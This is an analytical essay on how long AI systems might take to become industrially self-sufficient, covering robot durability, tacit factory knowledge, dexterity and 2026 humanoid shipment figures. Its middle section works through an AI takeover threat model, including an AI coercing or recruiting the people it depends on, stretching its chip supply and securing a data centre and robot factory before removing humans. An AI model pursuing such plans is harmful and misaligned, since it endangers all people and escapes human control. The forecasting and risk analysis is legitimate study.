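Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years just to get from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. He does not think anyone is close to making that first robot.

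Lee's pessimism comes partly from reporting on machines that spread more slowly than he had expected. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at George Mason University in Virginia. They worked well and seemed to need no breakthrough, yet they are still far from common. Lee could not say exactly why, but he suspected maintenance costs and the low profit on each delivery. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of rapid adoption, but a weaker one for industries where automation would be more profitable than it is in lunch delivery.

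Lee's argument about durability does not depend on profits. He contrasted a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. The number of robots at work depends on how long they last as well as on how many a factory makes:

robots in service = yearly output × working life in years

Factories that made ten million robots a year could keep 20 million in service if each lasted two years, but only about 830,000 if each lasted a month. Repairs make robots last longer but take up working time. If a robot breaks down after every 50 hours of work and another robot needs 10 hours to fix it, the robots spend a fifth of their working time on repairs. If each repair takes 50 hours, they spend all of it on repairs.

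Cotra suspects that poor software is the main reason current robots aren't very useful, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make many existing robots useful at once. If the problem is their hands and joints, someone has to build new hardware. Lee believes that even robots with bad hands could do a lot if they were cheap and reliable, since people could fit machines with bigger knobs.

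### How many people AI would still need

Because full self-sufficiency would come late, Cotra also proposed weaker milestones, such as how many people a population of AI systems needs and how skilled those people have to be. In one version, a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. When Cotra explained that she meant millions of robots, with only thousands of people doing what the robots couldn't, he still disagreed, though he was less sure of the number.

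His reason was that the work is spread out. Robots might do 99% of it at a mine in Chile, in a logging camp or up a telephone pole, but someone has to be at each site for the remaining 1%.

The size of this effect depends on the number of sites. Keeping one person on hand at a site at all hours takes about 4.2 full-time workers, since a week has 168 hours and each worker covers about 40. An industry with 100,000 such sites would need about 420,000 people, however little each of them did, and one with 2.4 million sites would need about ten million. A few thousand people would be enough only if the industry had fewer than a thousand sites, or if its faults could wait until someone arrived.

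Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Nobody knows the figure, and she would like someone to work it out and track it each year. She thinks the number matters most once it is down to thousands or hundreds, because an AI system might be able to coerce that many people or find that many willing to help it.

### Removing people too soon

AI Impacts, a research group, has argued that an AI system that killed everyone at almost the same moment, as happens in some accounts of AI takeover, would probably doom itself in a world like today's. People run the power plants and make the spare parts. The processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created.

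The post answers four objections:

- The AI could work out how to do everything by itself. Perhaps, but it could not be confident of this without trying, so it would be gambling its future on untested skills.
- It could test those skills first. People would find it much easier to notice an AI making chips or running its own grid than to notice that it was lying about its goals.
- It could force or persuade the necessary experts to work for it. There are many of them, spread across the world, which makes this harder than winning over a small group of its choice.
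- It might not care whether it survived. But the usual reason for expecting an AI to seize power is that it has long-term goals, and these normally require it to survive.

A reader objected that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways to reduce each difficulty. For example, an AI could stretch its existing stock of chips by running only a tenth of them at a time. If idle processors do not age, a stock of processors that each last five to seven years in use would then last 50 to 70 years. In another online discussion, a participant thought a careful AI would first secure a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people.

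The second answer is the weakest because it assumes that the AI would have to practise in secret. If companies automate mines and chip factories for profit, people will openly test the skills for it. The argument does give an AI with long-term goals a strong reason to keep people alive until its industry can run without them, but no reason to keep them alive afterwards, and the AI could still take control in the meantime.

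### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The lunar factory's designers saw information closure mainly as a problem of control and memory. An AI system would be much better at control, and it could know everything in the published literature. But it might lack tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and never write down.

Lee imagined that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, but their machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. AI Impacts makes the same point, adding that other organisations have found this expertise hard to copy. Good robot hands would not solve the problem, since most people already have good hands and still take years to learn a trade.

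Some of what the missing workers knew would survive. Textbooks explain how gases etch silicon. The settings for each machine are probably stored on the factory's computers, which an AI that helped run the factory could read, though an outsider could not. Cameras and sensors can record much of what technicians do. The hardest knowledge to recover would be how a fitting feels when it is tight enough, and what technicians remember about a fault that happened once, years ago.

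The first of Cotra's two replies was that companies will train AI on these jobs because replacing skilled workers is profitable. Lee was not sure that replacing them is profitable, because the routine work in chip factories is probably automated already and people are there largely to fix machines that go wrong. Training AI to make these repairs is also difficult, because each rare fault leaves few examples to learn from. Clara Collier, the moderator, added that companies have less reason to automate the many small suppliers further up the supply chain.

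Cotra's second reply was that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. People must have acquired tacit knowledge in much the same way, so dnhkng goes too far in calling it irreplaceable. Replacing it is a question of how many trials the system needs and how long each one takes.

Suppose a process has 30 settings, each either high or low. If each setting affects the result independently, 31 trials are enough to find the best combination, one to start with and one for each change. If the settings interact in arbitrary ways, finding it could mean trying all of the roughly one billion combinations. Real processes fall between these extremes, and experienced engineers are valuable in large part because they know which settings interact. An AI that understood the physics could rule out most of the combinations without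 trying them.

Thinking faster would not shorten the trials. If a wafer takes three months to pass through the factory and only the finished chip shows whether a change worked, the system gets four rounds of results a year. Twenty rounds would take five years, about as long as a processor in heavy use lasts. The system could speed this up by testing many wafers at once and measuring them after every step, if the measuring instruments still worked. It could also settle for simpler chips, which tolerate larger errors.

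An AI system could copy a skill from one robot to the rest, whereas the people in Lee's example would have to train thousands of technicians. Lee's estimate of decades therefore seems too long for a very capable system with plenty of working robots and intact factories. It is more plausible for a system with few robots, because every experiment would take robots away from repairs.

### Robots in late 2026

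How soon such a system could have the robots depends on an industry that is growing quickly from a small base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how fast output was growing:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
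| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Chinese companies make most of the humanoids. Fortune (2026) reports that AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, while the American firms Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most.

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Its later figures, reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), bring the total to over 38,000 by the end of September. However, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that counts more than 40,000 in the first half in China alone, so the true number is uncertain by a factor of about two. Counterpoint Research expects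 more than 50,000 for the whole year, about 3.1 times its figure for 2025, which means shipments would be doubling roughly every seven months.

The average price of a humanoid robot is already low. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* forecasts nearly 60,000 robots and $1.6 billion in revenue for 2026, or about $27,000 each. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot took in nearly $300 million in the first half of the year and shipped 9,700 humanoids, which comes to at most $31,000 each. Binder's model of an automated economy assumed a price of $30,000, but for a robot that could do any job, which today's robots cannot.

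Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Lee had said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number has risen rapidly, but robots used for entertainment are weak evidence that robots can do repair work, such as fixing a pump.

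Results from factories are better evidence, though the published ones come from the manufacturers. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from the company Aitu that separate pieces of fabric for sewing. Robots have long struggled to handle such floppy material. Aitu reports a 97% success rate with one type of fabric and product. At one piece every 20 seconds, that would mean a failure about every 11 minutes. Another robot, the G2, cut the time for tapping a hole in a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9.

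In a separate trial at an electronics factory, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. A run of that length cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, an error rate of about one in 760, which would mean an error roughly every two and a half hours at the trial's speed. The trial was also too short to show much about whether the robot would last for years. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that the company's robots can perform single processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people.

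### Robots that make robots

Robotic arms already help to make other robots, but nobody appears to have measured how much of the work they do. Most of the work of making a robot happens outside the final assembly plant. Denain and Rivière estimate from existing factories that plants able to assemble ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. If humanoids could replace those workers one for one, then even at the high estimate, the 120,000 humanoids could assemble another 120,000 in about four and a half days. Automating assembly would therefore save little labour, and the robots would still depend on the people who make their motors, gears and chips.

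The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gear units that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. One common design uses six of the planetary type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if they all went to that design. Reducers only need to be accurate to micrometres, so they are much easier to make than chips. More capable hands would increase demand, since the latest version of Tesla's Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand.

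Denain and Rivière expect supply to grow. They think factories could plausibly be making five to ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if robots became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. Their estimate assumes ordinary human management and leaves out most of the help robots could give in making more robots. If factories made ten million a year and each robot lasted two years, the number in service would level off at 20 million, which is within Lee's "tens of millions". Cotra's ten years therefore look feasible in terms of the number of robots. Making robots that last two years and can do the work is harder.

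There is much less evidence that AI can direct physical production, which is how Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin. In January 2026 Cotra said that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, could not yet run a vending machine profitably. Models have improved a lot since then, so the example may be out of date. Still, nobody appears to have published a case of an AI system managing the production of a complete machine from raw materials, whether people or robots did the physical work.

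### The problem of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, thinks better software will not make today's humanoids dexterous. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* explains that AI learned to handle speech, images and text from recordings that engineers already knew how to capture and process well. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Figure and Tesla train their robots largely on video, which shows where fingers go but not what they feel.

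The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. With normal fingertips she needs seven seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed them, she fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match and takes four times as long.

This experiment shows how much touch contributes, but she did light the match. She could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand. Many robots cannot sense forces at all, so a robot might do worse. A company would not want a worker who took four times as long, but that speed might be acceptable in a seed with no competitors. Touch matters more in jobs where a clumsy attempt breaks something, such as fitting a thin wire.

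There may also be ways around the problem. Collier noted that self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lasers, and other sensors might do the same for touch. Denain and Rivière point out that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Researchers at MIT attach a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels the forces on their joints, while the robot's sensors record touch. Brooks welcomes this work but considers it a long way from human dexterity.

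Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Aitu's estimate that its robot would pay for itself in about 18 months would count against this prediction if it held up, although a robot that handles one type of fabric may not meet his standard. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. His point about missing data is still sound, and it is the best reason to doubt that smarter AI could simply take over existing robots.

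### Is there a keystone?

A keystone would be a single addition that brought everything else within reach. To look for one, we can imagine an AI system with good software and a stock of computers but no general-purpose robots, and give it one thing at a time.

| Addition | While trade continues | If human labour vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled manipulation | Fewer people to hire | Existing plants can run and be repaired |
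| Chip making | One less supplier to depend on | Little use until something can maintain the factory |
| Power | Protection against disconnection | Computers run until something breaks |
| Human cooperation | Nearly everything the economy can make | Not available |

While trade continues, human cooperation extends the system's reach by far the most. People bring hands, eyes, practical skill and the legal right to buy things, and they already work at the mine in Chile. They are like the "vitamin parts" of every existing factory, which are the parts a self-replicating machine needs but cannot make. A system that relied on people in the long term would also have to keep farms, houses and hospitals going, so it would need a larger industry than a system that used only robots.

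Without people, an AI system would first need robots skilled at manipulation. A stock of solar panels and chips can last for years, but repairs can't be stockpiled. Skilled robots would still not be a keystone in the full sense, because the system would also need enough of them and would have to learn to make chips before its supply ran out. A system with a million good robots but only a few spare chips would gain most from chip making, because the value of a tool depends on what is already in the seed, as in the imaginary workshop.

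No single stage of the supply chain obviously makes the rest possible either. Globaia, an atlas of the physical industry behind AI, divides the chain into 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of these stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. A system that learned to replace one of those 32 would still depend on the other 31, unless it found methods that avoided them.

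Whether 32 gaps are much worse than one depends on whether the same ability would fill them all. A system with an independent 95% chance of replacing each stage would have only a 19% chance of replacing all 32. If one general skill in using robots and learning from experiments decided every case, the chance would stay close to 95%. Cotra expects such a general ability, whereas Lee expects a long series of separate practical problems. If Cotra is right, the nearest thing to a keystone is the ability to learn new physical work quickly, though the system would still need good enough hands to practise with.
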